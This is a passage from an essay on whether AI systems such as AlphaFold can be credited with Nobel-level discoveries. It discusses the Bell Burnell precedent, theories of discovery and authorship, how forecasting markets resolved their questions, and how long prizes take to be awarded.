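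The scruff could have been interference or a fault. She kept collecting data and took the problem to her supervisor, Antony Hewish. The source turned out to be sending radio pulses at extremely regular intervals. Astronomers eventually recognised it as the first known pulsar, a rapidly spinning collapsed star that sweeps a beam of radio waves across the Earth.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (1974) gave half of that year's physics prize to Hewish "for his decisive role in the discovery of pulsars" and the other half to Martin Ryle for his work on radio telescopes. Bell Burnell received nothing, although the Nobel Prize website's page *Antony Hewish* now names her and Hewish as the discoverers. Physics Today's *Q&A* (2019) reports that many people regard her exclusion as one of the worst in the prize's history.

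The astronomer Fred Hoyle protested within months. According to *Hoyle critical of Nobel award*, a 1975 newspaper report on Papers Past, he argued that pulsars would probably still have been unknown without Bell Burnell, whereas three or four other observatories could have done the follow-up work that Hewish guided. By that reasoning, the student had the better claim because her contribution would have been harder to replace.

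Bell Burnell herself defended the decision in her account. She argued that a supervisor is ultimately responsible for whether a project succeeds or fails, and that it is fair for the person who would take the blame for a failure to benefit from a success.

The three-person limit does not explain Bell Burnell's exclusion from the 1974 prize, because only two people shared it. The 2024 chemistry prize went to three people, so Evans's omission is weaker evidence of what the committee valued than Bell Burnell's.

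The 1974 prize is a precedent for crediting the person who directs the work over the one who finds the signal. If a committee could pass over Bell Burnell, who was eligible, it would almost certainly pass over a program, which is not. AlphaFold2's role still differs from hers, because she chose to pursue a strange mark on a chart that she could have ignored, and AlphaFold2 never makes that kind of decision.

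### How little the laureates' names reveal

A forecaster can measure how much the names reveal with the same rule for updating on evidence that applies to narrow and general systems:

odds after the award = odds before × P(only people named if the machine did most of the decisive work) ÷ P(only people named if people did most of it)

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that AlphaFold did most of the decisive work, which is odds of 1 to 4. The forecaster then learns that the laureates are Hassabis and Jumper. Given the rules and more than a century of practice, the committee would have named people whether or not AlphaFold did most of that work. The probability of human laureates is therefore 1 in both cases, and the odds stay at 1 to 4.

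A more cautious forecaster might allow a 1% chance that the Academy would have done something unheard of, such as changing the rules to honour the machine, if the machine had done most of the work. The ratio is then 0.99, and the probability falls from 20% to 19.8%, which is too small a drop to justify changing one's mind about AlphaFold.

The same calculation also counts against the opposite view, that a prize for AlphaFold's makers is a prize for AlphaFold, because the committee would have honoured the makers even if they had done nearly everything themselves.

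The award is still good evidence of significance. The statutes allow a prize only for work that experience or expert scrutiny has shown to be of outstanding importance, so an important result is far more likely to win than an unimportant one.

A forecaster estimating the machine's share of the work needs evidence that would differ depending on the answer, such as a complete record of what people did between setting the problem and receiving the result. Suppose the record shows no human intervention, and that this is six times as likely if the machine did most of the decisive work as if people did. The probability that the machine did most of it then rises from 20% to 60% (from odds of 1:4 to 6:4). The factor of six is invented, but even a factor of two would be far stronger evidence than the list of laureates.

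Part of this evidence exists for AlphaFold2, which is known to need no human help during a run. The evidence is weaker for the years before 2020, when people and partly trained networks were improving the method together.

Comparing experts with and without the program would also help. In the blind contest, skilled teams given the same sequences as DeepMind did much worse, but they lacked both its program and its researchers, so the contest cannot separate the program's contribution from the researchers'.

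The committee's reasoning would also be more informative than the names, because the rules restrict whom it can honour but not what it can write. This makes the Academy's published background to the prize useful. The confidential papers would be better, but the statutes keep nominations and opinions secret for at least 50 years, so until at least 2074 for this prize. The statutes also forbid any record of disagreement. Under the Academy's regulations, papers about a named person's research normally stay closed during that person's lifetime.

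AlphaFold therefore meets the condition of recognition if credit to people is enough, and fails it if the machine must receive the credit.

### Whether a discoverer has to understand

A theory of discovery might settle who discovered something if the prize cannot. Many philosophers think that a discoverer needs certain mental abilities. In *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, Duede and Friedman call this view Cognitivist and try to refute it.

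The view is appealing because it fits common intuitions about discovery. In 1974, Chinese farmers digging a well hit pieces of broken clay figures, which archaeologists identified as part of the Terracotta Army that guarded the tomb of China's first emperor. In 2004, Neil Shubin, Edward Daeschler and Farish Jenkins found the fossil of *Tiktaalik*, an animal between fish and four-legged land animals, after years of searching Arctic rocks for something like it. Most people would say the palaeontologists made a scientific discovery and the farmers did not, although both finds were important.

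The philosopher Marianna Bergamaschi Ganapini explains the difference by competence. On her account, a finding is a discovery only if it draws on the finder's competence in the field and the finder has some insight into that competence. Marta Halina adds that the finder needs general knowledge that carries over from one problem to another. AlphaFold2 does badly on all three criteria because it is a narrow system that cannot explain its results. Its confidence score is a kind of self-assessment, but Bergamaschi Ganapini doubts that estimating probabilities amounts to reflection.

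Duede and Friedman's main counterexample is Bell Burnell. She was in the second year of her doctorate, could not explain the scruff and did not know whether it conflicted with any theory. Hewish and others later explained its significance to her. Duede and Friedman argue that she plainly discovered the pulsar, so a discoverer does not need deep competence, reflection or general knowledge.

This example is weaker than they suggest. According to Physics Today, Bell Burnell had helped to calibrate and debug the telescope as well as build it. She therefore knew what ordinary interference looked like, which is presumably why she noticed the scruff. A defender of the Cognitivist view could reply that she had the competence the discovery required, even if she did not yet know the astrophysics.

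Duede and Friedman propose that a discoverer is whoever reveals or bridges a gap in knowledge, regardless of mental abilities. Bell Burnell revealed a gap, because nobody had known there was anything to explain. Shubin's team bridged one that biologists already knew about. The farmers did neither, since they hit the figures by accident and archaeologists did the work that followed. On this theory, a machine can be a discoverer without understanding anything.

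Their real case comes from mathematics. In the online bin-packing problem, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each has to go into a container before anyone knows what will come next. The aim is to use as few containers as possible. A standard rule puts each item in the container where it will leave the least room.

Researchers had a language model write packing rules, which were short programs that scored the possible containers for each item. A second program tested the rules on sample items and counted the containers each rule used. The researchers gave the best rules back to the model to improve, and repeated the cycle about a million times. This produced a new rule that packs items tightly but avoids leaving gaps too small for any item. Duede and Friedman credit the AI system with this discovery because its human designers could not have made it alone. The first of those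 designers, Bernardino Romera-Paredes, is also one of AlphaFold2's 19 equal contributors.

For proteins, they imagine a future AlphaFold that predicts the structure of a protein no human technique can map, and an automated system that builds a cure for baldness around it. They think it would be perfectly natural to say the structure had been discovered, and very strange to deny that anyone or anything had discovered it.

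The phrase "the discovery of the structure" would be natural, but it does not name a discoverer. People could use it equally well if they credited the program's designers, or the designers and the program together. Duede and Friedman themselves mention shared credit, so the example shows that a discovery took place but leaves open who made it.

The imaginary case is also more favourable to the machine than the real one. Duede and Friedman argue that a calculator doesn't make discoveries because it only speeds up work that people could in principle do already. Experimenters could in principle find most protein structures themselves, given enough time. By the same test, the real AlphaFold2 may have saved an enormous amount of time without discovering most of the structures it predicted. Its strongest claim to discovery would be the structures that experimenters have tried and failed to find.

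Duede and Friedman also take seriously an objection from some scientists, who told them that a discoverer needs standing, meaning that other scientists will consider its claims. They grant that current AI systems usually lack standing, but see this as an accident of history that people could change. They also say that calling a machine a discoverer does not mean it should win prizes. Dashun Wang went further, arguing in *Nature* in 2025 that prizes must recognise what machines contribute.

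### Whether a discoverer has to answer for the work

Journals faced a version of this question before the prize committees did. In the winter of 2022–2023, some researchers listed ChatGPT as an author of their papers. As *The ethics of using artificial intelligence in scientific research* recounts, some ethicists accepted this if the program had contributed enough, while others wanted to ban it from the preparation of papers altogether. Most journals decided that scientists could use AI if they disclosed it but could not name it as an author.

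Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, defend this rule for systems that can do research largely on their own. They distinguish causing something from being morally responsible for it. A three-year-old who breaks a plate in a shop has caused the damage, but the parent is to blame, because the child can't yet act on moral reasons. They think an AI agent, like the child, can cause a result but can't be held to account if the data turn out to be false. It therefore can't be an author, because an author has to be able to answer for the paper.

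Resnik and colleagues consider the case in which an AI agent has done almost everything and no human has done enough to count as an author. They would require people to contribute more from the beginning of the project. This protects accountability, but if every paper must have human authors however much the machine did, forecasters will learn as little about the machine's share from a list of authors as from a list of laureates. Resnik and colleagues partly make up for this by asking scientists to disclose exactly what the agent contributed, including whether it designed the experiments. Forecasters should use that disclosure, rather than the author list, to judge the machine's share.

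Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, disputes the premise that an author must be able to answer for a paper. He agrees that an AI system can't do this, but observes that many human authors can't either. In large collaborations, one person may understand the statistics and another the patients, and sometimes nobody can vouch for the whole. He sees three options. Journals could drop the responsibility requirement, in which case some AI systems already qualify as authors. They could enforce it strictly, which would disqualify a great many people. Or they could ask each author to answer only for their own part, which would let those people remain authors while still excluding AI systems.

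The AlphaFold2 paper illustrates Levy's point. Steinegger built a sequence database and advised on software for searching it, and few readers would expect him to defend the design of the structure module. The third option fits such a paper best because it would keep all 34 authors without adding AlphaFold2 as another.

Responsibility is also the best justification for giving the prize to Hassabis and Jumper in particular. They led the redesign, so they would have had to explain why if it had failed. Bell Burnell gave the same reason for accepting that the award went to Hewish. But responsibility is a reason to give someone credit and does not establish who found the answer. Resnik and colleagues could be right that no machine should be an author even if Duede and Friedman are right that a machine can be a discoverer.

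### Credit for the makers

Omar Yaghi, a 2025 chemistry laureate, expects credit to be assigned much as it was in 2024. He told Grove in July 2026 that AI would produce far more results than people could, so asking good questions would become harder than finding answers. He said it might take a roomful of people to connect a result to something society needs. He predicted that "the people who created that system" would get the credit. He does not expect AI to matter more than people in prizewinning research during his lifetime.

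The AlphaFold prize fits his prediction well. Hassabis and Jumper created the system, and other scientists have used it to answer their own questions. It was also an easy case, because the same people chose the problem and built the program.

With a general-purpose system, the people who build it and the people who use it to make a discovery are usually different. The engineers who trained Claude were not thinking about reverse transcriptases, and it was biologists who sent its agents to look for new enzyme systems. If ART turned out to deserve a prize, Yaghi's prediction would favour the engineers, while the pulsar precedent would favour the biologists, because they directed the search. This leaves aside Mestre's claim to have found ART first. The committee could name at most three people.

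## AlphaFold measured against each milestone

AlphaFold meets the milestones that require only an important result with a large contribution from AI, but fails those that require an autonomous scientist. A few milestones are worded too vaguely for a firm verdict.

Ross King, who led the work on the robots Adam and Eve and helps to organise the Nobel Turing Challenge, sets out criteria for achieving it in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026). The system has to contribute the decisive idea, work at a high and documented level of autonomy, and succeed on more than one problem, and independent researchers have to confirm the result. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025) proposes a much looser "Nobel-Turing Test", which either an autonomous agent or "a hybrid human-agent team" could pass by making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize.

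The table gives a verdict for each milestone and the condition that decides it. Some milestones cover only physics or mathematics. For those, the verdict is the one that would follow if the same wording applied to biochemistry.

| Milestone | Does AlphaFold2 meet it? | Deciding condition |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold's creators win a Nobel Prize, Metaculus and Manifold | Yes | Recognition, for people |
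| Discovery "thanks to AI", Manifold | Yes | Machine contribution, because help is enough |
| "Solve or substantially assist", Murphy and colleagues | Yes | Machine contribution, because substantial help is enough |
| *AI: Major scientific discovery by 2030* | Probably | Machine contribution |
| Solving a given problem without help, Manifold and Metaculus | Unclear | Machine contribution |
| Nobel-Turing Test, *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* | Probably not | Autonomy |
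| An AI wins a Nobel Prize, Metaculus | No | Recognition, for the machine |
| Alan Turing Institute's wording, quoted by Cristianini | No | Autonomy |
| Gil's requirement, in Scientific American | No | Autonomy |
| Nobel Turing Challenge, Kitano | No | Autonomy |
| Criteria for the same challenge, King | No | Autonomy |
| Hassabis's relativity test | No | Generality |

When AlphaFold misses a milestone, the reason is usually its limited autonomy. King classes it as "predictive scientific AI" because people defined its problem, fixed the form of its inputs and outputs, selected its training data and set its measure of success. He grades autonomy from 0 to 5. AlphaFold2 fits his level 1, at which a system performs one bounded task and people interpret the result. A level 4 system would form its own smaller questions within a broad field that people had chosen.

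King has a stake in his definitions, which make his own robot Adam the first AI scientist. Kitano disagrees, because he considers Adam automated but not autonomous. But AlphaFold would not meet either man's standard.

### The borderline cases

The Manifold question on a major discovery by 2030 requires work that deserves a Nobel Prize, and AlphaFold's makers have won one. The only doubt is whether AI made the discovery, but the question's creator never required that, so the natural verdict is yes. Scientists have mostly judged AlphaFold by a similarly loose standard. *Scientific slop*, an article on generative AI in genomics, notes that researchers have cited the program nearly 50,000 times and argues that they "valued the result, not the process".

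The milestones that require an AI to solve a given problem without human help are harder to apply, because the problem could be either to find the shape of one protein or to find a way of predicting shapes. AlphaFold2 solves the first without help in every run, but Jumper's team solved the second over several years, with the program as their solution. This ambiguity hardly arises for a Millennium Prize Problem, where the answer is a single proof.

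The Nobel-Turing Test looks easier to pass, because a team of people and AlphaFold did win the prize. The people in such a team could also meet the test's requirement to interpret the findings in a way that starts a "paradigmatic shift". But *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* uses "agent" for systems that can reason, experiment and improve their work step by step, and AlphaFold2 is not one. If any useful program counted as an agent, a team could pass with people doing all the reasoning, and the test would reveal very little about AI.

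### How the forecasting sites handled the prize

Metaculus resolved its question on whether AlphaFold's creators would win a Nobel Prize as yes, with little room for dispute because the criteria depended on a list of laureates. At one point between AlphaFold3's release and the announcement, traders on Manifold's version gave the award only a 43% chance by the end of 2029. Manifold's market *Will Demis Hassabis win a Nobel prize?* at one point stood at 27%. One trader there thought the committee was unlikely to reward "the proverbial 'institute director'", and judged from the AlphaFold2 paper that Hassabis had mainly been a manager.

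Metaculus correctly left open its question about an AI winning a Nobel Prize, though a careless reader of the news could have resolved it as yes. TweakTown's *AI just won a Nobel Prize* counted the chemistry award as AI's second Nobel, after the physics prize. *Editor's view*, a journal editorial, describes AlphaFold as part of a change in which AI "rather than human scientists" began to uncover truths about nature. Ball's (2024) headline, *Chemistry Nobel Awarded for an AI System That Predicts Protein Structures*, is more careful, because a prize *for* an AI system can go to the people who built it.

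The question on a major discovery by 2030 was harder to settle. One trader argued that AlphaFold's work was roughly of Nobel quality because it had already earned a $3 million Breakthrough Prize. Another proposed resolving the question as yes if AlphaFold won a Nobel, or if the market on its winning stayed above 95%. The 2024 award would have met that proposed rule, but the question creator's criteria do not include it.

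The 86% chance that traders on *AI: Major scientific discovery by 2030* gave at one point combines a forecast about AI with a guess about the creator:

P(yes) = P(AlphaFold counts) + P(AlphaFold does not count) × P(another discovery by 2030)

Suppose one trader sees an 80% chance that the creator will count AlphaFold and, if not, a 30% chance of another discovery in time. That trader's estimate is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 86%. Another trader, who puts those chances at 20% and 82.5%, gets 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.825, which is also 86%. They agree on the price, although the second trader thinks another discovery is nearly three times as likely as the first does.

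### One achievement, three dates

Loose wording can also make people appear to disagree when they don't. Suppose two forecasters have the same beliefs about what AlphaFold did and how AI will develop, and both are asked when AI will first make a Nobel-level discovery. One thinks an important result from a machine is enough and answers 2020, when AlphaFold2 succeeded in the blind contest. The other thinks the machine itself has to win the prize and answers June 2039, the Metaculus median. Their answers are 19 years apart. A quarter of the Metaculus forecasts fall after 2081, and if the second forecaster used that date instead, the gap would be 61 years. A third forecaster who waits for a prize but accepts human winners would answer 2024.

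Averaging many answers does not solve the problem. Suppose 100 experts share the same beliefs about AI, and 45 of them answer 2020, 10 answer 2024 and 45 answer 2039. The median is 2024. If six of those who said 2020 then decide that the machine has to win, and change their answer to 2039, the median also moves to 2039. A newspaper could report that experts had pushed back their forecasts by 15 years, although none had changed their mind about AI.

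The same thing happens with real forecasters as with these imaginary experts. In an article republished by Scientific American, Sam Rodriques, chief executive of the research lab FutureHouse, said in 2025 that AI could make a Nobel-worthy discovery "by 2030 at the latest". King said the question was whether it would take 50 years or 10. Both were talking about autonomous AI scientists, so AlphaFold did not count for them. The Manifold trader who thought the milestone might already have been reached could have agreed with either of them about the future.

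A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, a blog that runs a forecasting contest, had the same difficulty with a question about AI-created songs. The commenter's estimate ranged from about 80% to 5%, depending on whether a song counted if people had written it and AI only sang it. Another reader replied that the full criteria were one click away. Those criteria help contestants, but not people who later see only the question's title and the percentage.

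### The delay between discovery and prize

Another problem for forecasters who wait for a prize is that it may come decades after the discovery. *The Nobel Prize delay* (Becattini, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2014) compared the year of each prize with the year in which the laureates published the work, and found that the wait in chemistry has grown.

| Chemistry prizes | Within 10 years of the discovery | More than 20 years after it |
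|---|---|---|
| Before 1940 | 48% | 15% |
| After 1985 | 18% | 52% |

The wait has since grown longer. According to Scientific American's *Nobel Prizes Are Taking Longer to Award Groundbreaking Research*, chemistry laureates waited 30 years on average in the decade to 2023, longer than those in physics or medicine. Nobody knows exactly why. Committees may have a growing backlog of deserving work, or they may be looking further into the past because there are fewer great discoveries.

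AlphaFold2's wait of about four years was therefore very unusual. Grove puts it at two years, which is too short whether counted from the contest in 2020 or the published paper in 2021. Santo Fortunato, one of Becattini's co-authors, thinks the rare discoveries that attract a lot of attention still win quickly. Charpentier and Doudna, for example, won eight years after they developed CRISPR gene editing.

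A delay of 30 years would make the prize nearly useless for timing the progress of AI. If an AI system made a great discovery in chemistry today, the average wait would put the prize in 2056. Kitano set 2050 as the target for a machine to win, which would have required a discovery by 2020 with an average wait. The delay matters less to him because he treats the prize as a symbol, but the Metaculus question is about winning it. The median forecast there is 2039, and a 30-year wait would put the discovery in 2009, before DeepMind existed. Either the forecasters expect the prize to come much faster than usual, or they haven't allowed for the delay.

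The delay varies too much for forecasters to correct for it by subtracting a fixed number of years. In 2021, the community forecast for the Metaculus question *When will a Nobel Prize be awarded for COVID19-related accomplishments?* (citizen, 2021) was August 2027. The prize came in October 2023, almost four years earlier than forecast. A discovery may also never win, because the people who deserve the credit may die first. A milestone that depends on a prize for an AI system's makers could then stay unmet, however good the system was.

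### The case for waiting for a prize

Omar Yaghi gives the best defence of the delay. He told Grove that even when a discovery answers questions people have asked for 30 years, others need to know that it is "not just a flash in the pan". A committee that waits can see whether other scientists confirm the work and build on it. For example, ART, the enzyme system that Claude agents found, may turn out to be as useful as CRISPR or of little interest, and a committee that waits would not have to guess which.

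The Nobel committees are also independent. AI companies have an interest in announcing that their systems have made great discoveries, and their rivals have an interest in doubting it, but the committees gain nothing either way. They compare the work with everything else in the field, which a company announcing its own result has little reason to do.

Faster measures can mislead too. Metaculus' *Will an Alphabet company win the general category for protein structure prediction* (2021) concerned the 2022 round of the blind contest. Forecasters gave Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent company, a 90% chance, but the answer was no because DeepMind had not entered. Anyone who took the result as a measure of ability would have concluded that DeepMind had lost its lead.

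These are good reasons to trust a prize as evidence of significance, but not to use its date as the date of the discovery. A forecaster can get most of the benefit by backdating. The Academy's 2024 award confirmed that AlphaFold's 2020 achievement was important enough, so the forecaster should record 2020. Backdating helps with the historical record, but to know today what AI can do, a forecaster needs judges who can decide sooner.

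### A better wording

A bet between Tamay Besiroglu and the mathematician Daniel Litt is a useful model because its terms specify quality, autonomy and cost separately. Besiroglu (2025), in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*, bet that by March 2030 AI would be able to write number theory papers as good as those published in 2025 in *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. The AI has to work autonomously, without detailed mathematical guidance, and may use at most $100,000 of computing per paper. Litt is the judge even though he has bet on the outcome, and a public question would need judges with nothing to gain.

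A question about Nobel-level discoveries could separate the conditions in the same way. Whoever proposed a discovery would name the AI system and state the result in one sentence. The judges would then give a date for each of the following, or answer "not yet":

1. Significance: three specialists with no ties to the developer agree that the result is new and as important as work that has won a Nobel Prize. A later prize also counts, backdated to the publication of the result.
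2. Machine contribution: the system produced the stated result, and a public record shows that no person supplied it.
3. Autonomy in the work: the system directed the research from the problem to the result.
4. Autonomy in the choice: the system chose the problem.
5. Generality: the same system, without retraining or redesign, has produced new and publishable results in at least two other fields.
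6. Recognition: a major scientific prize has gone to people for the result, or to the system itself.

AlphaFold2 is a good test of this wording because people disagree about what its result was. The table shows the answers for two ways of stating that result.

| Condition | "A method that predicts protein structures accurately" | "Structures for most known proteins" |
|---|---|---|
| Significance | 2020 | When DeepMind published them |
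| Machine contribution | Not yet | When DeepMind published them |
| Autonomy in the work | Not yet | Not yet |
| Autonomy in the choice | Not yet | Not yet |
| Generality | Not yet | Not yet |
| Recognition | 2024, for people only | 2024, for people only |

The answers for the two results differ only on publication date and machine contribution. Most of the argument about AlphaFold is therefore about which result to count and which conditions to require. Showing that AI can produce important results requires only the first two conditions, and AlphaFold meets them if the result is the structures. Showing that science is being automated requires one system to meet the first five, which AlphaFold2 does not do whichever result is counted.

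The public record would be the hardest part to enforce, because the developer would usually have to supply it. King wants scientists to keep the prompts, the intermediate hypotheses and every human intervention. He also wants judges to weigh the interventions by importance, since supplying the key idea matters more than replacing a bottle of chemicals. Specialists might still disagree about significance, but they could give an answer within months, and a later prize could correct an answer that was too cautious.

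### Why the arguments will continue

Better wording would not end the disputes. *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, predicts that AI's part in discoveries will remain ambiguous. It describes AlphaFold as a huge breakthrough, but a computational one, and says some people might call such programs "souped-up supercomputers". On this view, more conclusive evidence would be a new concept, such as Darwin's natural selection, that people could understand and build on once it was explained.

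RAND argues that it is fairly easy to produce a correct result but hard to produce an interesting and important one, and that scientists judge importance partly by taste and fashion. Experts would therefore disagree about whether an AI system's idea was groundbreaking or obvious. People would also exchange ideas with the system, so nobody could say afterwards whose idea had mattered.

The prediction about credit fits AlphaFold well, but the prediction about importance does not, because few scientists doubted that AlphaFold mattered. RAND also doubted that an indisputable demonstration would come soon, though it thought pure mathematics the most likely field for one. Less than 18 months later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis obtained with Claude. The next day, Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change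 Everything* (2026) reported that the proof, 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, had already passed several independent checks. It would be hard to call this result obvious or unimportant. Euronews covered it under the headline *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026).

But the proof doesn't give people the understanding that RAND had in mind, because mathematicians don't yet know why the hypothesis is true. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Two weeks after the proof appeared, *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026) still reported that it had raised "difficult questions".
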